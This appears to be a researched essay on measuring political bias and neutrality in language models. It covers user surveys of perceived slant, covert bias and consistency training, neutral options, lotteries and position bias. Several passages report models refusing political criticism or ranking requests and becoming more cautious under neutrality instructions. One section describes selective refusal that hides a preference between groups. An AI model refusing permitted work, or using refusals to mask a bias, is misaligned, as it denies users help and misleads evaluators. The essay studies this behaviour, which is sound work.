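Graders could agree perfectly on answers that liberal or conservative readers find unfair. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans whether, and in which direction, 24 models' answers to 30 political questions slanted. On 18 of the questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models as slanted to the left. Democrats perceived this slant too, though less strongly than Republicans. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant.

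Democrats also noticed the slant, which makes the result hard to dismiss as a partisan complaint. The result is compatible with Anthropic's high scores because the questions were different. A model could write equally good speeches for campaigners on both sides and still lean left when a voter asks an open question about health care.

Perceived slant has its own weaknesses as a measure of neutrality. If the evidence on some question favours one party's position, an accurate answer may look slanted to readers of both parties. Readers are also judging individual answers, and some forms of slant are visible only when one compares how a model treats two sides. (Asking whether both sides approve of an answer equally is a different test again, since people can approve of an answer that they think leans their way.)

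### Covert bias

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of slant, which they call covert political bias. In their main example, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity and then Islam. The model listed ten kinds of harm connected with Christianity, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to authoritarian politics. It first declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam, then offered a short critique that mostly blamed particular governments, movements and interpretations. Either response might seem reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the other.

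The researchers compiled a list of 38 techniques that can produce such differences, in seven categories. "Nut-picking", for instance, means presenting the most extreme members of a group as typical. Even word order can matter. Saying that a speech "was received well" but "included several controversial claims" makes it sound worse than giving the same two facts in the opposite order.

The test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to argue both for and against each topic. A grader then scores Sentiment Consistency by comparing the two responses side by side and rating whether their rhetoric shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It scores Helpfulness Consistency by rating each response separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

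Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model could do well on either one by taking a shortcut. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but helps neither. A model that enthusiastically adopts whatever position the user requests is helpful, but the researchers expect it to score low on Sentiment Consistency because each response is manipulative.

Neither name fits its measure well. Helpfulness Consistency is an average of separate ratings, so it doesn't measure consistency between sides. If the three ratings count as 0, 50 and 100%, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50%, the same as a model that partially helps both. Sentiment Consistency does compare the sides, so its name implies that two equally fiery speeches for opposite causes should score well. If the grader marks them down anyway, as Phan and colleagues expect, the score partly measures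 how one-sided each text is. The same two speeches would presumably pass Anthropic's even-handedness measure.

### Consistency training

Phan and colleagues then tried to train covert bias out of Qwen3-14B, a small open model from China. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's responses and gradually shifts the model towards the kinds that get higher rewards. They trained helpfulness on about 500 prompts and balance on about 500 others.

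For the helpfulness prompts, a grader scored each response from 0 (refusal or extreme hedging) to 5 (direct and thoughtful help), and higher scores earned more. For the balance prompts, the researchers first generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning example response on each topic. The grader placed the model's response on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), where 3 is the midpoint between the two examples. It also gave the response a second helpfulness score. The reward was a product:

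reward = r_bias(b) × r_help(h)

Here b is the position on the left–right scale and h is the second helpfulness score. The first factor is highest when b is 3. The second is zero for a broken response, small for a noncommittal one and large for a helpful one. Because the factors are multiplied, a perfectly balanced but unhelpful response receives little or no reward. If the researchers had added the factors instead, the model could have received much of the reward for balance alone.

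The table gives results for the trained model and most of the commercial models in the comparison. The last column shows the models' scores when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's public set of paired prompts. A dash there means they reported no score.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
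| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model beat every commercial model on all three measures. The gain in even-handedness is the most convincing because Anthropic's prompts differ substantially from those used in training. The Sentiment Consistency score is less independent of training because the graders used the same list of 38 techniques in both training and testing. However, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader in training and GPT-5.5 in the test, and they report that other graders rank the models in the same order.

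GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score about 90% on even-handedness but only about 40% on Sentiment Consistency. Both measures are meant to capture equal treatment of the two sides, so a company and its critics could cite very different figures, both accurate, for the same model. Scores can also vary widely among one company's models. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's own test and Grok 4.3 scored 53% here, though the versions differed and the settings may have too.

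Phan and colleagues also checked whether instructions alone would work as well as training. They gave Claude the public system prompt that Anthropic wrote to make it even-handed. Sentiment Consistency rose, but Helpfulness Consistency fell at about the same rate. This suggests that Claude became more balanced partly by becoming more cautious.

The training also had an effect outside politics. Before it, Qwen3-14B valued lives in every other racial group well below white lives on the exchange-rate test of Mazeika and colleagues, the reverse of what Arctotherium found for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. After it, the exchange rates for the other groups were much closer to 1, which represents equal value. Across race, religion, political orientation and public figures, the distance from equal valuation fell by 24% to 67% on a logarithmic scale. Perhaps training a model to treat political sides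 alike also makes it treat people more alike, but the evidence comes from a single small model.

The method's main weakness is that it defines balance as the midpoint between two example responses that another model wrote. If the left-leaning examples are mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint will be too far to the right, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would reproduce the error. The choice of pairs raises a similar problem, because someone had to decide that Obama is the counterpart of Reagan and that Islam is a "left-coded" topic. If one member of a pair deserves more criticism, equal criticism of both isn't obviously neutral.

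### Arguing for both sides and choosing one

All these tests examine how a model argues, so a model can pass them and still take the same side whenever it has to choose. It might write excellent speeches for both campaigners, then recommend closing the treatment programme every time someone asks how to vote. Anthropic's test includes questions about what the model would support, but the grader compares the quality of the two answers and doesn't record which side the model takes.

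There is evidence that models favour one political side when they choose. Phan and colleagues cite David Rozado, who gave political orientation tests to 24 models and got consistently left-of-centre answers. They also cite Potter and colleagues (2024), who found that 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. In the same study, 935 voters held short conversations with a model, and roughly 20% of the Trump supporters reported weaker support for him afterwards. A model's preference may therefore influence people who never asked the model to choose.

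One reply is that users rarely ask models how to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week that autumn, about 0.01% of US conversations contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, so roughly one in fifty of those included such a request. But the report also says that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, where many voters probably know little about the options. A model's lean could matter most there, because voters have less information to weigh against it.

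Another reply is that a model's political choices are too unstable to count as preferences. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that answers to political-compass tests depend heavily on the exact phrasing. That is a good reason to distrust a score from one questionnaire, but it is a weaker reply to Potter and colleagues' finding, since 18 models choosing at random would not all have favoured the same candidate.

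Equal treatment and balanced choices are best reported separately. Phan and colleagues measured both. For the second, they had the trained model choose between US policy proposals and compared its choices with politicians' positions. The model's preferences became more centrist, but the researchers also describe them as in the same range as before, so the shift was presumably small compared with the rise in the consistency scores. Which result matters more depends on what the model is for. A campaign office that uses a chatbot to draft speeches needs equal treatment, but a council that lets a model rank budget proposals needs to know which proposals the model tends to rank first.

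### Equal space and due weight

Giving both sides the same space can also make a weak position look much stronger than it is. Wikipedia's editors rejected equal space for this reason. Their neutral point of view policy requires articles to cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, a principle they call due weight. A view's popularity among the general public or Wikipedia's editors does not count. The article on the Earth therefore gives no space to the modern belief that the Earth is flat.

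Suppose 95 of 100 reliable studies find that the hospital's programme saves lives and 5 find no effect. An article that covers both conclusions equally gives half of its space to 5% of the studies. A reader who knows nothing else about the programme will probably conclude that researchers are evenly divided.

Defenders of paired prompts can answer that the tests mostly cover requests for one side's case. A campaigner who asks for a speech against the programme wants the best honest case against it, not a survey of the research. Due weight is a better standard for default responses, which a model gives when nobody has told it which side or style to take. Both research groups' stated aims are compatible with this division. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and to be accurate on every topic. Phan and colleagues want their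 training to affect only what is contested between left and right, not consensus positions.

But the division doesn't fully protect the test. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask what research supports a position, and the grader looks for similar strength of evidence on both sides. If one side has 95 studies and the other has 5, an accurate model will give unequal answers and may lose points, while a model that exaggerates the five studies may gain some. Testers can reduce this problem by leaving out pairs with lopsided evidence or by grading factual accuracy separately.

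Due weight works less well for the values in a dispute. Studies can show how many lives the programme saves, but a count of studies can't determine how many lives would justify a tax rise. An editor could count how often each moral view appears in reliable publications, but a minority view would then get less space just because fewer authors hold it, which is a strange way to settle a moral question. Equal space isn't right for every value question either. Few people would want a balanced answer to Fisher and colleagues' question about whether we should have slavery.

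The most defensible rule is probably to give factual claims due weight and treat disputed values equally. A voter who asks whether the programme works would then learn that it does, according to nearly all the studies, and a voter who asks whether the town should pay for it would get a fair account of both campaigns. But the two sides of a political dispute often disagree about which sources are reliable and which value questions are open.

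## Refusal to rank

A model can stay out of such disputes by not ordering the options at all. Under this definition, a neutral model gives the hospital administrator no verdict between patient X and patient Y. Models do this in three ways, which are not equally useful to the administrator:

- The model gives no answer. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined how models handle political criticism. Some refused briefly without explanation, while others cited legal, policy or safety reasons.
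- The model answers "no preference". This is easy to count but ambiguous. It can mean that the two claims are equal, which is strictly speaking an ordering, or that the model cannot or will not compare them.
- The model describes what speaks for each patient and stops there. This helps the administrator most, but it is the hardest to score, because someone has to check that the description doesn't favour one patient.

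### The neutral-option experiment

Khan and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with and without a neutral midpoint to find out whether the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported depended on forced choice. Each option saved the life of one person from a named country. The researchers ran all 55 pairs of the 11 countries three times in each order, for a total of 330 ratings on each scale.

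They then converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them for each country, so a country that the model neither favours nor disfavours scores 0.5.

On the five-point scale, GPT-4o always chose "No preference", so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, the scores spread out into a hierarchy. A bias towards the first option can't explain this hierarchy, because it would cancel out across the two orders in which the options were presented. But the four-point scale exaggerates weak preferences. Its two mildest ratings convert to 0.33 and 0.67, so even a very slight preference for one country is recorded as a gap of a third.

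The result also doesn't settle the size of the original rates. Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life, whereas Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people and fitted curves. The ratings therefore don't show whether GPT-4o's ratio of 10 American lives to 1 Japanese life would hold if the model were offered a neutral option.

### Whether forced choice creates the preference or the neutral option hides it

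Khan and colleagues think forced choice largely created the hierarchy, but the midpoint may instead have allowed GPT-4o to avoid expressing a real preference. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, takes the latter view. It defends forced choice because models learn in training to hedge when asked for a value judgment, and a choice between two options gets past the hedging.

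GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so its ratings can't settle the matter. When a model uses the neutral option only sometimes, a tester can check whether its remaining choices lean the same way as under forced choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports this check for ten models on several benchmarks. In the benchmark closest to the hospital case, the model decides which of two people gets something desirable. The table shows half of the models. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model chose women and how often it chose men.

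| Model | Gap under forced choice | Share of "Prefer not to answer" when available | Gap in the remaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.4 | 91.9% | 32.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0 | 96.3% | 1.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 39.2 | 83.2% | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.2 | 93.1% | 24.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.6 | 38.4% | 35.0 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that frequent declining is poor evidence that a model is unbiased, and the table supports them. Ministral declined 83% of the time and leaned as strongly as before in its remaining answers. Their claim that the neutral option barely changes the remaining preferences is harder to accept. It holds on the benchmarks where models seldom declined. But on the benchmark above, the gap shrank by more than five points for four of the ten models and grew by more than five for two. On another benchmark, built from ambiguous situations, it shrank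 by more than five points for nine of the ten.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives better evidence that models can keep the same ranking when offered a neutral option. The researchers gave 13 models conflicting claims from different kinds of source and let them answer "Can't be answered". Eleven models ranked the sources exactly as they had under forced choice. However, most models didn't choose the neutral option in most cases, so it could obscure less of their ranking than GPT-4o's midpoint answers did. The method is still useful because it measures the probability a model gives to each answer, which can show a lean even when declining is the most likely answer.

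Findings by Mahajan and colleagues partly support the opposite view. They compared two rankings of 16 values for each model, one based on its answers to abstract questions and the other on its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. When models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, the rankings agreed much more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Apparently, the answers that models gave only because they had to choose had been adding noise. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few choices were left to rank. Forced choice probably reveals existing preferences in some comparisons and creates them in others.

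### The small-improvement argument

Even a sincere "no preference" can mean either that the options are equally good or that they are not equal but neither is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers aren't equal.

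Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out in three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

So A and B aren't equally good, because if they were, anything better than A would also be better than B. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, would reserve that word for values with no common unit of measurement, which people can sometimes still rank.

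Philosophers disagree about what the argument establishes. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, holds that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but Mozart is clearly more creative than some bad sculptor. If that sculptor improves in small steps until he equals Michelangelo, she argues, no single step could make him incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Boot rejects her argument and sides with Raz, who took such options to be incomparable.

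John Broome thinks the comparison is merely vague, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. His argument relies on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. This means there can't be a grey area between two options being incomparable and one being better, because that option would already be better in the grey area. Broome considers it undeniable that comparisons have grey areas, so he rejects incomparability. Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle. Others suggest that we don't know enough about the options to rank them.

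Someone testing a model doesn't need to resolve most of this dispute. If two options are equal, a small improvement to one should settle the choice between them, but it may not under parity, vagueness, ignorance or incomparability in Raz's sense.

### A small-improvement test for models

Suppose patients X and Y would each gain ten years from the treatment, and a model answers "no preference" in all 100 runs. The tester repeats the question with an extra month for Y, then with the extra month for X instead, and then tries five years in place of a month. The table shows how often four imaginary models pick the patient with the extra time. In all other runs they answer "no preference".

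| Model | Extra month for X | Extra month for Y | Five extra years for X | Five extra years for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 92 | 94 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 95 | 6 | 100 | 91 |

Model A was indifferent, since a month is enough to settle its choice in either direction. Model B behaves as if the two claims were incomparable within some range, or it may treat a month as too small to matter. To rule that out, the tester should check that it prefers ten years and a month to ten years for the same patient. Model C probably follows a rule against ranking, and the tester could narrow down which rule by removing the group labels from the question. If C then picks the patient with five more years, the rule concerns comparisons between groups. If it still declines, the rule covers patients in general.

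Model D had a hidden preference. It said "no preference" at first, but a bonus of one month was enough to make it choose X and not enough to make it choose Y. Khan and colleagues' experiment lacks this kind of evidence. If an equally small bonus moved GPT-4o off the midpoint for every country, its "No preference" would suggest equal weighting, whatever hierarchy it produces on a four-point scale. If some countries needed a much larger bonus than others, GPT-4o would have a preference that its midpoint answers didn't show.

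The test needs many runs, because a model that switches 10% of the time would show no switch in about one in eight tests of 20 runs each.

The closest published experiment may be the one in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). It used 100 "ladders", each a series of seven versions of one outcome from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The pass rate averaged 59.5% across 16 model configurations, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

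This doesn't show that the models found the options incomparable. Ajayi and colleagues used forced choice, so no model could say "no preference", and they interpret the failures as incoherence. The criterion is also strict, since one reversed answer in 20 can make a ladder fail. But the results call for caution about the small-improvement test. A model can recognise an improvement and still choose erratically between the improved option and something else, so one failure to switch is weak evidence of anything.

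Models may also fail to decline when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) included selection problems with no solution, where "none of the above" was correct. GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. When the given preferences didn't determine an answer, switching between free text and multiple choice made a significant difference in 39 of 79 comparisons. A tester who sees a model name a patient therefore can't assume that it had a preference, because it may just be bad at recognising that nothing settles the question.

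### The same models as answerers and judges

How often a model declines to take sides also depends on its role. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models about 900 questions on which people disagree, and used each model in four ways:

- As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable.
- As a comparing judge, it read two short texts for opposite answers and chose the better one or declared a tie.
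- As a scoring judge, it gave each text a separate score from 0 to 10, and identical scores counted as neutral.
- In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy named a winner or a tie.

The table gives the share of neutral results on 100 controversial questions, such as whether the DREAM Act, a US immigration bill, is good for America.

| Role | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
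|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer | 90% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Comparing judge | 1% | 18% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |
| Scoring judge | 18% | 23% | 32% | 26% | 30% |
| Judge of a debate | 11% | 28% | 17% | 64% | 38% |

A different model comes first in every row, and the order of the roles also varies. On moral dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral in 40% of cases as an answerer, 60% as a scoring judge and 3% as a comparing judge.

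Part of the drop comes from how Radharapu and colleagues define neutrality. A judge that prefers the better-written of two texts hasn't necessarily taken a side on immigration, and the researchers note that judges respond to reasoning and presentation. Identical scores are also easier to reach when most texts get high marks on a coarse scale. But text quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because each judge declared ties at about the same rate no matter which model had argued the debate.

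All four roles included an explicit way to be neutral. In an early trial without one, GPT-4o often picked a side. The administrator should therefore test a model in the role it will have. A chatbot that calls the choice between X and Y debatable might still prefer one almost every time the hospital asks it to compare two referral letters.

### Three ways to count a refusal

A tester has to decide how to score a refusal, and the *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) shows how confusing this can be. This website of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ranks people, companies and countries by how models choose between them. It covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. One question is which of two countries the model trusts more "to be a force for good in the world". The model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B. It answers twice,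 with the countries in the opposite order the second time.

For the rankings, the Center for AI Safety drops refusals and unreadable answers. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each country (or person, or company) a strength s and predicts that the AI picks i over j with probability

P(i over j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

The strengths become Elo scores, as in chess, through the formula 1500 + 400 × s / ln 10. However, the downloadable files on individual pairs use the label "tie" both for refusals and for position bias, where the pick changed with the order. Two people working from the same dashboard can therefore count the same refusal differently. The files also list the winner in each order, which should help to separate refusals from position bias.

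The choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a model is asked to choose between X and Y 100 times, and it picks X 15 times, Y 5 times and refuses 80 times.

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 15 of 20 | X wins 75%, a lead of 191 Elo points |
| Scored as ties | (15 + 40) of 100 | X wins 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points |
| Scored as failures | 80 of 100 | The model fails 80% of the time |

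Under the definition in this section, the same 80 refusals would be successes, and the model would be 80% neutral. Dropping refusals makes sense for someone who wants to know which way a model leans when it chooses. Scoring them as ties suits a hospital that draws lots whenever the model declines. If users need an answer, a refusal is a failure. OpenAI's test of political bias counts some refusals against the model. Testers should publish the three raw counts so that readers can apply a different rule.

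### The status quo and selective refusal

Critics of this definition object that refusing to rank can favour the status quo. Suppose that when the model returns no verdict, the hospital's software gives the place to whichever patient was referred first, and that this is the patient from group X in 70 of 100 pairs. A model that always declines gets a perfect score under this definition, but patients from group X get 70 of the 100 places.

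The objection that refusing to rank favours the default option is strong when the default takes over automatically. It is much weaker when a doctor reads the model's description of both cases and then decides, because the doctor still makes the decision and has better information. The objection also doesn't show that a ranking would be more neutral, since the model's ranking might favour the same option. A tester can at least find out what happens after a refusal and report who benefits.

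Selective refusal is a more serious problem, because a model can rank groups by choosing when to decline. For example, a model might judge 100 pairs of people, each with one person from group X and one from group Y. The person from X would gain more from the treatment in 50 pairs, and the person from Y would gain more in the other 50. The model might pick X in 45 of the first 50 pairs and decline in 5, then pick Y in only 5 of the other 50 and decline in 45. Its refusal rate would be 50%, which sounds cautious, but 45 of its 50 verdicts would favour X.

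Users are unlikely to notice this because each sees only a few answers. The Oversight Board makes a similar point about political speech. It says that refusals differ across models and jurisdictions, that people around the world may not know they are affected, and that a refusal in an underlying model can suppress criticism in every product that uses it.

An AI model can also indirectly rank two groups, X and Y, that it refuses to compare. Suppose it picks X over a third group, Z, and Z over Y, each 90% of the time, but refuses every comparison of X with Y. If a tester drops the refusals and fits a Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply (9 × 9 = 81), which gives a 98.8% predicted chance that the AI would pick X over Y. That figure may be a fair estimate of a hidden preference, but it may be wrong if the AI refuses because it has a rule against that particular comparison.

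A model can have a good reason to refuse some comparisons and not others. For example, it may decline to choose between two patients who would gain about the same, but choose when one would gain twenty more years, because it is responding to the benefit. A tester can check this by swapping the patients' group labels and changing nothing else. If the refusals change with the labels, the model is treating the groups differently, even if it rarely chooses between them.

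## Random choice

A model can't always decline to choose, for example when the hospital's software has to assign the one free place in the programme. On this definition, a neutral model that has to choose gives each option the same chance, which is 50% for two patients and 25% for four. A single answer can't show whether the model is neutral, since even a fair draw between two patients admits one and leaves out the other.

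### Taurek's coin

The best-known defence of drawing lots is the philosopher John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines that he owns a life-saving drug and that six strangers will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six have a 50% chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

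In one argument, Taurek says that if David owned the drug, he would wrong nobody by taking it himself. Taurek thinks that someone who cares about David may do for him whatever David may do for himself, and concludes that outsiders have no general duty to save the five.

Taurek also argues against adding up different people's losses. If five people die, none of them loses more than David would. Taurek would add up the value of objects, so if a fire threatened six equally precious ones, he would rescue five rather than one. But a person's death matters to him because of what it means to that person, and nobody experiences the five losses combined.

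Taurek does not treat the coin toss as a strict rule. If David were his friend, he would give David the drug. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, reads him as describing what he would do, not what morality requires. Taurek's essay supports random choice only for someone who is equally concerned about everybody and owes nobody anything special. A hospital's model should be equally concerned about everybody, but the hospital may have special obligations to some people. Taurek accepts that an army doctor with the army's supply of the drug has a duty to five soldiers, and that the doctor's liking for a sixth person doesn't cancel it.

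### Whether numbers should count

Derek Parfit rejected both arguments in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). David may be allowed to favour his own life, but Parfit questioned whether that permission extends to an outsider who has nothing to lose. He also thought equal concern is the reason to save the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

John Broome takes a position between them. He holds that fairness means treating equal claims equally. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that it is therefore perfectly fair to give everyone the same amount of a good, even if that amount is nothing. If the good is a single place in a treatment programme, perfect fairness would require leaving it empty. A lottery is less fair, but it treats the claims equally in one respect and fills the place. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) holds that when we can save either five people or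 one, a coin toss is the only fair procedure, but we should save the five without tossing because the greater good overrides fairness. Someone can therefore accept that a coin toss is neutral and still not want a model to use one.

A third option is a lottery weighted by the number of people in each group. One way to run it is to draw one of the six names and save that person, along with anyone who can share the drug with them. The table compares the three procedures.

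| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 83% | 17% | 4.3 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |

With fifty people against one, always saving the larger group saves 50 people on average, a weighted lottery about 49, and a coin toss 25.5. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, notes that the weighted lottery has perhaps had the least support of the three, but argues that the published objections don't refute its fairness. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, describe such lotteries as a balance between comparative fairness (how people fare relative to each other) and absolute fairness (whether they get what they have a claim to).

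Tossing a coin is easiest to defend when the groups are nearly the same size, because the expected loss, compared with saving the larger group, is half the difference between them. For groups of 1,000 and 1,001 people, that is half a life. For this reason, Lawlor denies in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that we have to choose between counting numbers and valuing equal chances.

"The same chance" is ambiguous when the groups differ in size. Taurek's coin gives each option the same chance, while the weighted lottery gives each person's name the same chance of being drawn. If a question offers a choice between 100 people from group X and 200 from group Y, the neutral share of answers for Y is 50% under the coin and 67% under the lottery. Someone who counts every life equally would expect 100%. The administrator's question avoids this problem because it has one patient on each side.

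Even with one patient on each side, random choice and equal weighting can lead to different choices. The philosopher Frances Kamm described a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a sore throat. If equal weighting counts every small benefit, it favors the second option. *How to count sore throats* (Bourguignon and Mossé, 2025) defends tossing a coin. It argues that letting a sore throat break the tie is disrespectful because it would deprive the other person of a 50% chance of living. A tester can add a trivial benefit to one side and see whether the model still chooses each side about half the time.

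### Why a tie leads to a lottery

Social choice theory, the study of rules that turn votes into decisions, also provides a formal argument for chance. In this field, "neutrality" has a narrow meaning. A rule is neutral if it treats the options alike, so that when every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too. A rule is anonymous if it treats the voters alike, so that only the number of votes for each option matters.

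The standard result is May's theorem, which Kenneth May proved in 1952. For two options, majority rule is the only rule that always returns a result (a win or a tie) and is neutral, anonymous and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that an option that is tied or ahead wins if one voter moves towards it.

May's theorem allows ties. When the number of voters is even, no neutral and anonymous rule can always name a single winner. Suppose four members of the hospital's ethics committee vote, Ana and Ben for patient X and Cara and Dan for patient Y.

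1. Assume that the rule names X as the winner.
2. Now all four members switch their votes. By neutrality, the winner must be Y.
3. The count is still two votes each, and only the people behind the votes have changed. By anonymity, the winner must still be X.
4. The rule can't name both, so the assumption was false. The same steps rule out Y.

The proof works for any even number of voters who split in half. Giving the chair a casting vote breaks anonymity, and letting ties go to X breaks neutrality. To keep both, the committee must accept no verdict or use a lottery. The lottery must be fair because, if p is X's chance of winning, neutrality makes that chance 1 − p when all the voters switch sides, while anonymity keeps it at p, so p = 1/2.

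A model choosing between two patients with equal claims is in much the same position as the committee. If it always picks one and never varies its answer, its choice must depend on something other than the claims, such as a patient's name or the order of the list.

The theorem also helps show where Taurek and Parfit disagree. If the six strangers each voted for their own rescue, the vote would be five to one. Taurek's coin toss would still treat the voters alike and the options alike, but its result wouldn't depend on the count, so it isn't positively responsive. Parfit's "more count for more" needs something like positive responsiveness as well as equal treatment.

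### What an even split can hide

A model can pick X in half of all runs without making a fair draw. It may have position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it comes first or second. It may also react to the wording, or give strong but opposite answers about different patients that cancel out in the average.

The table shows how to tell these apart, using four imaginary models. Each entry gives two percentages, which are how often the model picks X when the prompt lists X first and how often it picks X when the prompt lists Y first. Each order has 100 runs. The second pair is two other patients from the same groups.

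| What the model does | Pair 1, wording 1 | Pair 1, wording 2 | Pair 2, wording 1 | Pair 2, wording 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws fairly | 51 / 48 | 49 / 52 | 50 / 47 | 53 / 50 | 50 |
| Follows position | 98 / 3 | 97 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 98 / 2 | 50 |
| Follows wording | 97 / 96 | 4 / 3 | 98 / 95 | 2 / 5 | 50 |
| Has opposite preferences | 97 / 96 | 96 / 98 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 50 |

All four models get a perfect score in the last column. Swapping the order identifies the second model, and repeating each order shows that the first model's answers vary even when the prompt is unchanged. To identify the other two, the tester also has to change the wording and the patients. The last model's choices might even be justified, for instance if X is much sicker in the first pair and Y in the second.

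Testers who don't swap the order of the people in a prompt can mistake position bias for a bias about people. *The Order Effect* (2025) warns that an order-dependent answer could lead researchers to debate gender bias. If every prompt listed a woman first, the model that favors the first position would choose the woman about 98% of the time and seem to prefer women.

Testing whether a model chooses randomly also takes many runs. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time, so ten runs can't distinguish a fair draw from a clear lean. In about 95% of tests, a model that chooses fairly between two options will pick X 40% to 60% of the time over 100 runs, and 45% to 55% of the time over 400 runs. The tester must also check the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At a temperature of zero, a model that gives X a probability of 51%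 will in principle pick X every time.

### The dispute over averaging the two orders

Exchange-rate studies present each pair of options in both orders and average the results, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. Critics objected that in several cases the order influenced the answer more than the model's preference did, which suggests that the preferences are weak. Mazeika and colleagues responded by adding an appendix to their paper, in which they argue that always answering "A" is a strategy models have learned for forced choices between options they value about equally.

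Their clearest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. The researchers also found that, for a wide range of models, utilities fitted to averaged answers better predicted choices left out of the fitting.

The critic who reran the exchange-rate code reported an extreme case of order dependence. GPT-4o-mini had a 68% chance of taking $30 over saving a person's life when the life was listed first, but almost always chose the life when the money was listed first. It is hard to believe that the model was indifferent between the two. But the exchange-rate paper's lead author couldn't reproduce the result. When the critic repeated the prompt, the model sometimes leaned towards the money and sometimes strongly towards the life. The critic also came to think the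 argument about indifference made sense.

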